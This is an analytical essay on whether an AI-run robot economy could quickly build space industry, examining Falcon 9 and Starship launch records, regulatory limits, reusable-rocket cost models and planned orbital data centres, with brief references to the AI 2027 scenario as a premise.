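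Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho wrote the reply in Epoch AI's newsletter as their own opinion, not the organisation's. They argue that Cotra's conclusion depends on how hard each technology is, which almost nobody has studied, but they don't claim she is wrong. Studying this doesn't require a model of superintelligence, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could do something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But a task that the expert-level AIs couldn't do might still be possible for smarter ones.

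The time needed for building and testing limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. If a project would take ten years, six for design and calculation and four for building and testing, infinitely fast thinking would still leave the four years, a speed-up of only two and a half times. A hundredfold speed-up is possible only if building and testing take up less than 1% of the original schedule, which seems very unlikely for most space hardware.

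The time spent on design, simulation and planning would shrink the most. AIs could work through thousands of engine designs at once, order parts in advance and prepare the next test during the current one. Better simulations could also save some physical work by reducing the number of prototypes needed. A robot factory could build 20 different test rockets to fly in the same week.

Tests that depend on earlier results still have to happen in sequence. A bearing that must survive a year of lunar dust needs a year's trial, unless engineers can wear it out faster in a chamber on Earth. More robots speed up construction, but concrete still needs time to cure, and someone has to supply the first robots. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, as Denain and Rivière note, despite enormous government funding and the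 urgency of war.

These delays add up quickly on another world. If each generation of lunar machinery took three months to build and deliver, then had to work for six months before its faults showed, five generations would take nearly four years. The race ending leaves less than five years between the robots' departure and the completed rings. Trials on Mercury would take longer, because each would begin with a journey of more than three months.

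AIs also can't get practical experience by thinking. In a debate with Cotra, Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on that work because it is profitable, and that more general AIs could learn an unfamiliar job by doing it badly at first and improving. Her reply is strong for chip plants, where AIs can learn from experts. But they could learn lunar mining only by trial and error, most of which has to happen on the Moon.

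So Cotra's year or two could be about right for the designs and still be far too short for the industry. Nanotechnology would be the exception. If AIs could go straight to microscopic machines that multiply in days in a laboratory, without a large industrial base, most of the delays from construction and testing would shrink too. Cotra counts this as a separate route to AIs that no longer need people. No estimate of its difficulty settles whether it would take them two years or fifty, which is the gap that Denain and Ho describe.

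Even a flawless growth model would not show whether an industrial explosion will happen. An Effective Altruism Forum user made this objection when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, writing that Binder's analyses show that an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The calculation assumes AI that can do all human work, and informed people disagree about when that will exist. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

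Binder does offer an argument about likelihood, based on politics rather than the tables. If a state or country banned the robots, its neighbours would grow rich and well armed, so sooner or later some government would allow them. That makes an industrial explosion hard to prevent permanently once the technology exists, though regulation could delay it by years. The argument is weaker for expansion into space, because arms and wealth both come from factories on Earth, and a country could outgrow its rivals for a decade without sending any machines to the Moon.

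## The launch record and how fast it has grown

A robot economy would need many more launches than anyone makes today to send large numbers of machines to other worlds. Launches are easy to count, so we know much more about how fast companies have added them than about how fast robots might build factories.

### Falcon 9

Most of the recent growth comes from one rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9. Its first stage, the booster, usually lands and flies again, but SpaceX has to build a new second stage for every flight. The table includes Falcon Heavy, a rarely flown version with three boosters.

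| Year | Falcon launches | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | about +20% |
| 2019 | 13 | −38% |
| 2020 | 26 | +100% |
| 2021 | 31 | +19% |
| 2022 | 61 | +97% |
| 2023 | 96 | +57% |
| 2024 | 134 | +40% |
| 2025 | 165 | +23% |

The counts from 2022 on come from Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*, though its figure of 98 for 2023 seems to include two Starship tests. The 2020 figure is from Foust's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025* (2026), and the others are from a blogger's tally, STEMGeeks' *2025 Rocket Launches in Review*.

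The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calculated that SpaceX's Falcon launches had grown by 38% a year for eight years. That figure measures growth in the cumulative total, which rose from 46 launches by the start of 2018 to 593 by the start of 2026. The number of launches per year grew by about a third annually over the same period, and that growth has slowed every year since 2022. Brooks considers 38% very high for any complex technology and admits that he didn't expect it.

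Launch growth may have stopped in 2026. By late September, American rockets had made 121 attempts to reach orbit, according to the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's online log, *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages). Most but not all of these were Falcon launches, so Falcon seems unlikely to beat its 2025 total. The world had made 226 attempts and was on course for about 305 for the year, down from a record 329 in 2025. Starburst's *Global orbital launches hit record high in 2025* had predicted that Falcon launches would peak, because SpaceX plans to move Falcon's work to Starship.

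Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, reports that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings beyond late 2028 for small satellites that share a rocket, so a shortage of customers doesn't explain the pause. But much of the earlier growth came from SpaceX launching its own satellites. Of the 165 flights in 2025, 123 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service.

Rockets differ in size, so tonnes are a better measure than launches. Jonathan's Space Pages puts the world total at 3,194 tonnes in 2025, up 26% from 2,539 in 2024, and at 2,121 tonnes by late September 2026, slightly behind 2025's record pace. SpaceX's prospectus for its 2026 share sale, as reported in the Miami Herald, gives the company's own tonnage as 1,210 in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, more than 80% of the world's. The 2025 figure is 82% of the 2,700 tonnes in BryceTech's *Global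 Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, but only 69% of the Jonathan's Space Pages total. By either count, about 20 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each would match the world's 2025 total.

SpaceX reached these numbers by reusing boosters. The Miami Herald reports that 157 of the 165 flights in 2025 flew on used boosters, and that SpaceX had reused one of them 34 times. Every flight delivered its payload and only one booster recovery failed, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025*. At the record turnaround of nine days, a booster could fly 40 times a year, so in principle five boosters could have made all 165 flights, though SpaceX still had to build a new second stage for each one.

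### Starship's first 15 flights

SpaceX designed Starship to remove that limit by having both the booster (Super Heavy) and the upper stage (Ship) fly back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them. Full test flights began in 2023. The arms caught boosters on Flights 5, 7 and 8, according to Smith (2026) in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*. But SpaceX lost the upper stage on Flights 7, 8 and 9, all in early 2025, Moneywise reports.

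The 2026 flights went better, though each had problems. On Flight 12, in May, an engine-timing error left the booster pointing about 90 degrees off course, and it hit the Gulf of Mexico at about 1,450 kilometres an hour. Canales writes that air traffic controllers held five aircraft clear of the debris and that the accident grounded Starship for 52 days. Flight 13, in July, released 20 working Starlink satellites, but on a path that fell short of orbit, so they burned up about 20 minutes later. Its booster needed 13 engines for the landing burn, but only five fired.

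Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on Flight 14, and released 26 satellites. SpaceX had planned a 10-hour mission but cut it short after an engine problem (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). Ship came down under control in the Indian Ocean after about three hours.

Flight 15 took off on 13 November. Ship released another 26 satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas the next day, where the launch tower's arms caught it, the first time they had caught an upper stage. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) gives the total flight time as 22.5 hours. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but a fuel alarm made it divert to the sea.

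SpaceX has caught both stages, but never on the same mission. It has flown used boosters twice but has not yet reflown a Ship. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, notes that the company hasn't shown a quick turnaround with either stage. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, explains that engineers must first inspect the heat shield and engines of the Ship they caught.

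For industry beyond Earth orbit, refuelling may matter more than the catch. Ship uses most of its propellant getting to orbit, so several more launches have to refill it before it can take a heavy load to the Moon. SpaceX has not yet moved propellant from one Ship to another in orbit. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general found that the demonstration of this transfer was a year behind schedule.

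### Rival rockets

No other company is close. New Glenn, the large rocket built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, also has a reusable booster. On 28 May 2026, a New Glenn exploded during a pre-launch engine test. Canales reports that the explosion destroyed the rocket, which was about to carry 48 of Amazon's internet satellites, and heavily damaged the only working pad Blue Origin had for launching New Glenn.

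China made 92 launches in 2025, more than any country except the United States. But they carried only 338 tons in total, according to Aviation Week, or under four tons per launch, compared with more than 13 for SpaceX's Falcons. China is designing the Long March 9, a rocket of Starship's size, and has planned to fly it in the early 2030s.

*AI 2027* describes the United States and China arming as near equals, but China would start far behind in heavy rockets. A Chinese superintelligence could close some of the gap by studying Starship, because SpaceX broadcasts its tests and often explains what went wrong, but it would still have to build the engine plants and launch towers.

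### Musk's forecasts

On 4 August 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX would probably be making "at least one flight a day, possibly more" in about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). At the time, the company hoped to fly the next Starship in late August. That flight took off at the end of September, and the next came 46 days later. To meet the forecast, SpaceX would have to cut the time between flights from 46 days to one day in about nine months.

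Musk's record of predicting Starship's progress is poor. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022. On 28 September 2019 he said he hoped to reach orbit within six months, and Starship did so exactly seven years after he said it. Brooks made his own predictions about SpaceX in 2018, partly in response to such statements. Starship progressed even more slowly than he predicted, though some people had thought him a pessimist.

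SpaceX has done much better at predicting how often Falcon would fly. It aimed for 100 launches in 2023 and made 96, then aimed for 144 in 2024 and made 134. In its 2026 prospectus, it predicted that Starship would start delivering payloads in the second half of the year, which it did. So the company's targets deserve some trust when they involve more of what it already does or a step only a few months away, but daily Starship flights are neither. Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX puts Starship delays at the top of the prospectus's list of risks and warns that it might not launch often enough.

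SpaceX's longer-term target is 10,000 launches a year. Musk has given 2030 as the date for Starship. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, that the company wants to reach that rate within five years, according to Reuters' *SpaceX aims for 10,000 annual launches within five years, FAA says* (2026).

Going from 165 launches a year to 10,000 means multiplying by about 61. If launches grow by a fraction g each year, the number of years this takes is

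ln(10,000 / 165) / ln(1 + g)

At Brooks's 38% growth, reaching the target would take about 13 years, until 2038. It would take about 20 years at 2025's 23% growth, and about six if launches doubled every year. To reach it by 2030, SpaceX would have to more than double its launches every year for five years.

That calculation treats Starship as a continuation of Falcon. SpaceX made four Starship flights between January and mid-November 2026, and to go from four a year to 10,000 by 2030, flights would have to increase sevenfold every year. Falcon never grew that fast, even when it was flying only a few times a year. But SpaceX needs far fewer Starship flights than Falcon flights to lift the same mass, so the tonnage could still grow enormously even if growth in the number of flights is disappointing. At 150 tonnes each, 10,000 flights would lift 1.5 million tonnes, nearly 500 times what the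 whole world launched in 2025.

### Permits, launch sites and fuel

Daily flights would also exceed what the American government currently allows. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gives a limit of 25 Starship launches a year at Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas. *Fully reusable rockets* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency approved up to 44 a year from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. SpaceX has applied for a licence for up to 76 more from neighbouring Cape Canaveral, according to *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida* (Bower, 2026). With that licence, the three sites would allow 145 launches a year, or about one every two and a half days.

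SpaceX wants to raise the Texas limit to 100 launches a year and later to 456, with launches only from Monday to Friday. The FAA must first study the effects on wildlife, air, water and noise, among other things. Its review for Kennedy Space Center took nearly two years, according to Tribou in *FAA dismisses airline, sonic boom concerns*. If the Texas study takes as long, it will end in late 2028, more than a year after Musk's date for daily flights. Even at 456 launches a year per site, reaching 10,000 would take 22 sites.

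In July 2026 the FAA proposed speeding up launch licensing by letting itself waive requirements from 13 laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act. The astronomer Kelsey Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objects that reviews under these laws are how people find out what rockets do to the environment. She also points out that one FAA forecast has up to 507 licensed launches and reentries in 2036, while another has 10,000 a year by 2035, a difference of a factor of 20. Each Starship flight counts at least twice in these totals, at launch and at reentry, so even the larger forecast would allow at most about 5,000 Starship flights a year.

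Launch sites need open water or empty land beneath the flight path, and there are few good ones. Three sites in Florida and California handle 83% of American launches, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Initiatives* (2026), in which the department asks for ideas about where to build more. The FAA is also considering "priority airspace" for rockets. Airlines have objected to Starship flights from Florida, but the FAA approved them.

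Safety could limit launches more than paperwork does. The FAA's head told Reuters that he would need to see better reliability before approving 10,000 launches a year. Brooks counts one failure in Falcon's 593 launches. If Starship did as well, 10,000 flights a year would still mean about 17 failures. If each one grounded the fleet for 52 days, as the accident on Flight 12 did, Starship would hardly fly. Either rockets would have to become many times safer, or governments would have to accept frequent accidents and let the remaining rockets keep flying after each one.

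Fuel is plentiful. For 10,000 flights a year, SpaceX would need about 10 million tonnes of methane, which is less than one large American export terminal ships in a year. Getting propellant to the pad is a large job, however. Forethought puts the amount at 4,500 tonnes per launch, so a site with one flight a day would need a 20-tonne tanker lorry every six or seven minutes, day and night. It would make more sense to lay a gas pipeline and build plants on site to liquefy the methane and extract oxygen from the air.

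Burning that much methane would produce about 27 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 3% of what airliners emit. Scientists know less about the effects of the soot and water vapour that rockets leave in the upper atmosphere, or of metal from satellites that burn up on reentry. The FAA approved the Florida launches although its review identified noise and risks to wildlife and air quality, according to Williams (2026), in *Feds issue environmental approval for SpaceX rocket launches in Florida*.

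### What an AI could do differently

Humans managed all these launches, and some of what slowed them wouldn't slow a superintelligence. It wouldn't need paying customers, and in a special economic zone it wouldn't have to wait two years for an environmental review. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, no humans are left to object to launch noise by the time the robots leave for other worlds.

Wartime Germany shows what a government can do when it stops caring about such things. In the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe, while it was losing, Germany fired 3,172 V-2 missiles by Brooks's count, or about 13 a day. But a V-2 weighed only about 13 tonnes and flew once, without reaching orbit. All 3,172 together weighed about as much as eight fully fuelled Starships. The V-2 makes daily launches seem less far-fetched, but it doesn't show that anyone could launch and recover something as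 large as Starship every day.

The test flights are better evidence of what would slow an AI down. SpaceX had plenty of money and some of the world's best rocket engineers, and it still needed 14 flights to reach orbit. Better simulation might have caught the timing error on Flight 12, but it is less likely to predict exactly how thousands of heat-shield tiles will wear over 30 reentries, because small differences in how workers fit each tile affect the result. An AI with robot factories could fly many test rockets at once, so it could probably do in one year what took SpaceX three or four. That is only a guess, because nobody has run a rocket programme with dozens of spare vehicles and no fear of losing them.

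Falcon's growth rate is a poor forecast for a robot economy because SpaceX never had factories that doubled every few months. It is only a lower bound on what is possible, since an AI with the same factories could presumably do at least as well as SpaceX.

However, the space industry in the scenario endings may not need a very high launch rate to get started. If SpaceX used all 145 annual flights, it could put about 22,000 tonnes a year into low Earth orbit. By Metzger's ratio, that is enough to land 54 of NASA's 100-tonne seed factories near the Moon's poles.

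Launch capacity becomes a problem later if the lunar factories keep needing parts from Earth. At 80% closure, the imports for one seed factory's first ten doublings would take about 530 Starship flights, or one a day for 18 months. Because imports grow with the industry, a year with 10,000 flights would then support only about four more doublings. After that, making more of the parts on the Moon would help far more than building another launch site.

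## What reusable rockets cost and how cheap they could become

Nobody will fly thousands of rockets a year unless each flight is cheap for what it carries. The cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit on a two-stage rocket is roughly

(B₁/n₁ + B₂/n₂ + O) / m

where B₁ and B₂ are the costs of building the booster and the upper stage, n₁ and n₂ are the number of flights each one makes, O is the cost of operations and refurbishment for one flight, and m is the payload in kilograms.

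Forethought's figure of $90 million for a Starship is $60 million for the booster plus $30 million for Ship, the upper stage. If each flies ten times, the booster costs $6 million per flight and Ship costs $3 million. Adding $5 million for operations brings the total to $14 million per flight, or the $93 per kilogram quoted earlier for a 150-tonne load. The table shows how the result changes with the number of flights.

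| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Build cost per flight | Operations and refurbishment | Total per flight | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90M | $5M | $95M | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36M | $5M | $41M | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9M | $5M | $14M | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6M | $4M | $7.6M | 150 | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.8M | $3M | $4.8M | 150 | $32 |
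| 100 | 100 | $0.9M | $2M | $2.9M | 150 | $19 |

Flying a vehicle ten times instead of once cuts the build cost per flight by $81 million, but going from ten flights to 100 cuts it by only another $8 million. After that, the cost depends more on operations than on hardware. Forethought assumes that practice will cut operating costs from $5 million to $2 million a flight. If they stayed at $5 million, 100 flights per vehicle would bring the cost down to $39 per kilogram, not $19.

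SpaceX has to buy propellant and run the launch site no matter how often it reuses a rocket. Forethought estimates that propellant costs $0.9 million per flight and launch-site operations perhaps $1.1 million, which puts the minimum cost at about $13 per kilogram, or $10 if a later Starship carries 200 tonnes. An article in The Space Review reached a similar figure by analogy with airliners, estimating that a rocket used for thousands of missions might cost $2 million to $3 million per flight.

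SpaceX's public target is less ambitious than the bottom of the table. The company says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by "99% or more" from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, or to $185 or less. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives the target as $10 to $100 and traces it to one assumption, that a $90 million vehicle can fly 100 times. With a 150-tonne payload, that would bring the hardware cost down to $6 per kilogram, but operations would have to become very cheap too.

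### The inputs that matter most

Starship's payload is one of the less certain numbers. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes with full reuse, and hopes that a later one will carry 200. With a 100-tonne payload, launch would cost $140 per kilogram if each stage flew ten times, and $100 if each flew 18 times. With Forethought's figure of 150 tonnes, nine flights per stage would be enough to reach $100. SpaceX expects one Starship to carry up to 60 of its newest Starlink satellites, but the two flights that have reached orbit carried 26 each.

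Reusing Ship matters even more. If SpaceX threw away every Ship, each flight would still cost $35 million, or $194 per kilogram, even with a booster that never wore out. Ship is also much harder to bring back, because it returns from orbit at nearly 8 kilometres a second. A booster turns back at roughly a quarter of that speed, so each kilogram has only about a sixteenth as much energy to lose. Ship's underside heats to more than 1,400°C. SpaceX has not yet flown the same Ship twice, and Elon Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem".

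Even if the heat shield survives, reusing the Ship may not save money. Every extra $1.5 million of repairs per flight adds $10 to the cost per kilogram. If replacing tiles and servicing engines added $20 million per flight, a Starship whose stages each flew ten times would cost as much per kilogram as one that discarded its Ship after every flight, partly because a Ship that lands carries less cargo.

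Accidents also limit the average number of flights per Ship. If one landing in 20 destroyed a Ship, Ships would average about 20 flights, however durable the tiles were. An average of 100 flights requires a loss rate of 1% or less. Falcon boosters did better than that in 2025, but nobody has achieved such a low loss rate with an upper stage. Fortune (2017) reported that in April 2017 Musk was "fairly confident" of reusing Falcon's upper stage by late 2018, but SpaceX never did. Blue Origin studied a reusable upper stage for New Glenn from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved it.

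In a note quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), the satellite analyst Tim Farrar warned that without full reuse a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram. That is more than four times Forethought's $228 per kilogram for a Starship on which only the booster is reusable, because Farrar's cost per launch is about two and a half times as high and he assumes 100 tonnes of payload instead of 180. He also expects SpaceX to fly less often, because it would have to build a new upper stage for every flight and refurbish each booster. Farrar wrote this in May, before SpaceX caught a Ship. The catch makes this scenario less likely, but it will remain possible until SpaceX reflies Ships cheaply.

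### The Space Shuttle

NASA promised something similar in the early 1970s. Both stages of the original Space Shuttle design were meant to land on a runway and fly again within 160 hours. According to The Space Review, NASA planned 40 flights a year at $10.5 million each, or about $55 million in 2010 dollars. *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program* (2011) puts the actual cost at about $1.5 billion per flight, which is 27 times as much. With a full load of about 27 tonnes, that was more than $55,000 per kilogram.

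Budget limits had pushed NASA into a partly reusable design for the Shuttle. It discarded its large fuel tank on every flight, but its two solid-fuel boosters parachuted into the Atlantic, where ships recovered them (The Planetary Society, *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*). Workers then took the boosters completely apart and inspected tens of thousands of heat-shield tiles on the orbiter, the part that carried the crew (Orbital Radar). NASA had expected this difficulty. At a 1969 symposium, a speaker quoted in the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* listed a heat shield that needed little refurbishment among three critical problems. Another, which the speaker thought might be even harder, was a system that would let the crew check and operate the vehicle with little help from the ground.

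The Shuttle also flew too rarely. It made 135 flights in 30 years, or between four and five a year, and NASA had to pay for its workforce and buildings however often it flew. *The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011), a blog post, puts the break-even point at about 25 flights a year. The $1.5 billion average includes development and all these fixed costs, so an extra flight in a given year would have cost much less.

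Until 1986 NASA charged customers far less to launch commercial satellites on the Shuttle than the flights cost, and taxpayers paid the difference. The low price made the Shuttle look like a better cargo rocket than it was.

Webb (2016), in *Is It Worth It?*, argues that the Shuttle is a poor example for or against reuse, because it was also a laboratory, a repair vehicle and a way to bring cargo home. That is a good reason not to expect Starship to cost as much as the Shuttle did. But Ship has to survive re-entry at the same speed, so the Shuttle's tile problems are still relevant.

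### Falcon 9

Falcon 9 shows that reuse can save a lot of money when refurbishment is easy. A new booster costs $28 million to $30 million and routinely makes 30 to 35 flights, according to SmallSat News (2026), so the booster costs about $1 million per flight. According to *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, Musk has put the other costs of flying a used Falcon at about $15 million, including $10 million for a new upper stage and only $250,000 for refurbishing the booster. To refurbish it, technicians X-ray the propellant tanks, clean the landing legs and engines, and occasionally replace a part such as a turbine, according to Xataka On's *What Used to Cost $1.5 Billion Now Costs SpaceX Only $15 Million*.

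Together these figures give about $16 million a flight, compared with about $44 million if SpaceX built a new booster each time. That saving of nearly two-thirds is close to the booster's share of total cost, which Musk put at 60% in 2018, according to Inverse's *SpaceX*. At 2025's average load of about 13 tonnes, a flight costs roughly $1,200 per kilogram. The full cost must be higher, because Musk's numbers are several years old and leave out most of the cost of launch pads, engineers and development. Soon after the first booster landing in 2015, The Space Review's *Increasing the profit ratio* estimated a total of $20.8 million a flight for a booster that flew ten times, which looks like a good forecast.

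SpaceX has passed on little of the saving from reuse to its customers. A Falcon 9 launch had a list price of $61.2 million in 2017, when analysts expected reuse to lower it by about 20%. The price is now $74 million, which is probably slightly lower after inflation. Canales reports that the list price for small satellites sharing a rocket has risen from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000. SpaceX says that more reuse in 2025 reduced the amount it wrote off for wear on its rockets by $240 million, while its average price per launch hardly changed. The company has no close rival and a queue of customers, so it has no reason to charge less.

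Prices per kilogram can also mislead because customers usually pay for a whole flight. In an example from Webb, a satellite grows from 500 to 2,000 kilograms during its design. The price per kilogram halves, from $100,000 to $50,000, but the launch bill doubles to $100 million.

For the scenario endings, the cost of a launch is more relevant than its price, because an AI that owned the rockets wouldn't pay itself a profit, just as SpaceX doesn't on Starlink launches.

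### Why low costs need something to launch

The formula leaves out SpaceX's fixed costs, which it must pay however often it flies. The company has invested over $15 billion in Starship, including $3 billion on research and development in 2025. If fixed costs stayed at $3 billion a year, they would add $138 per kilogram at the 145 flights a year that American regulators might soon allow, which is more than Forethought's whole estimate of $93. They would add $20 per kilogram at 1,000 flights a year and $2 at 10,000.

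But 145 full Starships would carry about seven times as much as the whole world launched in 2025. Finding enough cargo is an old problem for reusable rockets. Webb counts 86 launches worldwide in 2015, shared among 21 kinds of rocket. In early 2016 the head of Arianespace, the European launch company, argued that reuse pays only if the rocket flies many times, and that there weren't enough customers for that many flights. He was right that reuse needs many flights, but SpaceX became its own customer by starting Starlink. It tells investors that it did so partly because it expected its launch capacity to outgrow demand.

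Reuse leaves the factory with even less work. If every Starship lasted 100 flights, 145 flights a year would wear out only one or two. SpaceX has talked of building one a day, and a factory of that size could hardly keep the cost to $90 million each if it built only one or two a year. Falcon has already had a mild version of this problem. In 2025 SpaceX set aside an extra $51 million for surplus and obsolete stock, mainly because reuse had reduced its need for spare parts.

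Starlink alone can't create enough demand for launches. Replacing all of its roughly 9,600 satellites every five years would take only about 32 Starship flights a year, at 60 satellites each. NASA's Moon missions will add some flights, but orbital data centres are the only planned business that could need thousands. Roulette and Wang report that SpaceX would need thousands of launches to put up 100 gigawatts of AI satellites a year. The satellites can't pay for themselves until launches are cheap, which in turn requires launching many satellites. SpaceX could get around this by launching at a loss for a few years, if investors let it.

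A robot economy could break it more easily, because a central planner could order 10,000 flights in advance without having to find customers. The planner would still need cargo worth sending. Payloads usually cost far more than their launches, so cheaper rockets alone might not add many flights. Robots that made satellites and mining machines cheaply would probably add more.

### What changes if robots do the work

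The build cost would probably fall the most. A Starship contains a few hundred tonnes of stainless steel, which would cost one or two million dollars at ordinary prices. Most of the $90 million therefore goes to labour, machined parts and the factory, all of which robots could make cheaper.

That could make full reuse unnecessary. If robots built a Starship for $9 million, SpaceX could throw both stages away and still launch for $70 per kilogram, less than Forethought's $93 for a $90 million Starship that flies ten times. Reusing the booster ten times and discarding only Ship would cost $48 per kilogram, with operations still at $5 million. Discarding Ship on 10,000 flights a year would take 60,000 upper-stage engines and more than a million tonnes of steel, less than a thousandth of what the world's mills produce. The engines would be harder to supply than the steel, but an economy that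 makes a million robots a month could plausibly build them, and it could keep building new Ships if the heat shield proved too hard to reuse.

Disposable Ships would also save time. Finding out whether a Ship can make 100 flights requires flying one 100 times. At Falcon's record turnaround of nine days, that would take almost two and a half years, and building more Ships wouldn't shorten it.

Operations would become cheaper too, because robots could inspect tiles and run launch pads. Forethought calls its $13 floor "practically irreducible", but more than half of it is ground work. Propellant costs only about $6 per kilogram of cargo. Under the rocket equation, each tonne delivered requires about 30 tonnes of propellant unless engines or structures improve. The price of propellant could fall with the price of energy, since the methane alone holds about 100 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram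 that reaches orbit.

Such savings would matter little for the first step beyond Earth, a seed factory on the Moon. By Metzger's ratio, a 100-tonne factory there requires about 400 tonnes in low Earth orbit. Launching that would cost about $37 million at Forethought's $93 per kilogram or $400 million at Farrar's $1,000, and AI companies already spend far more than either amount on a single data centre. By contrast, lifting *AI 2027*'s trillion tonnes from Earth would take $6 quadrillion of propellant at today's prices, or about 50 years of the world's economic output.

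## Computing in orbit: plans, cost models and first hardware

SpaceX and several rivals want to fill their rockets with orbital data centres, but so far only a few small ones have flown.

### What has flown and what companies plan

In 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Late that year it trained a language model in orbit, which was a first according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Axiom Space launched its first data-centre units in January 2026. China has more such satellites in orbit. By May 2026 its Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 in operation and had run Qwen3, an Alibaba language model.

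An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could power over a million of them. The first missions showed that AI chips can work in orbit, but didn't test whether thousands can work together there or how much that would cost.

The plans are much larger. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly tight clusters of satellites carrying the company's own AI chips, with the first launches as early as 2027. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications to American regulators for 88,000 satellites from Starcloud, 51,600 from Blue Origin and a million from SpaceX. But Vermij, an analyst quoted by S&P Global, warns that companies launch far fewer satellites than they apply for. SpaceX, for example, sought 42,000 Starlink satellites and has about a quarter of that number in orbit.

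The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, approved SpaceX's Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. The FCC's order, quoted in David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026), gives as a reason that SpaceX will "pioneer emergent technology". It covers up to a million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. The satellites would normally communicate by laser through Starlink, with the radio links only as a backup. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the order doesn't show that any Starmind satellite is operating yet.

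To keep the licence, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all one million by 2040, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. By the first deadline, the robots in *AI 2027*'s race ending have been spreading through the solar system for about three years. Meeting the last deadline could mean adding 250,000 satellites a year, about 100 times as many as SpaceX launched for Starlink in 2025. Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

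SpaceX risks little by holding the licence. Canales (2026) notes in *Starmind* that the FCC required no bond and declined to judge whether the business could make money. Satellite Today (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SpaceX has warned investors that it might not. Yet in its application, which the FCC (2026) quoted when it invited comments in February, SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the Sun's power. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output.

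### Why sunlight is cheaper in orbit

The main attraction of computing in orbit is abundant solar energy. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a panel receives 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre about 95% of the time, for an average of roughly 1,290. On the ground, sunlight peaks at about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a good site averages about 280 to 320 once nights, clouds and low sun are included. The panel in orbit therefore gets four to five times as much light, near the top of Forethought's range of three to five.

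It also needs hardly any storage. Forethought estimates that supplying one kilowatt around the clock from solar panels and batteries on the ground takes about $20,300 of equipment, of which $14,000 is batteries. Using a gas turbine as backup lowers the total to $5,590. In orbit, a Starlink-style array that does the same job costs $1,198 and weighs 17.6 kilograms. Orbit is then cheaper than solar and gas if launch costs less than

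(5,590 − 1,198) / 17.6 ≈ $250 per kilogram

This calculation is too favorable to orbit because it spreads the cost of equipment in both places over five years. Satellites may last only that long, but solar panels and turbines on the ground last for decades. If all the ground equipment lasted 20 years, five years of use would cost about $1,400, only $200 more than the space array, not counting launch.

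### Comparing whole data centres

Forethought's comparison of complete data centres corrects for this by spreading the cost of ground-based buildings and power equipment over 20 years. The table gives the cost of one gigawatt of computing for five years. Every case includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware, which the last column excludes.

| Case | Launch cost per kilogram | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
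|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | None | $37.6B | $12.0B |
| Ground, solar and batteries | None | $42.5B | $16.9B |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | None | $36.8B | $11.2B |
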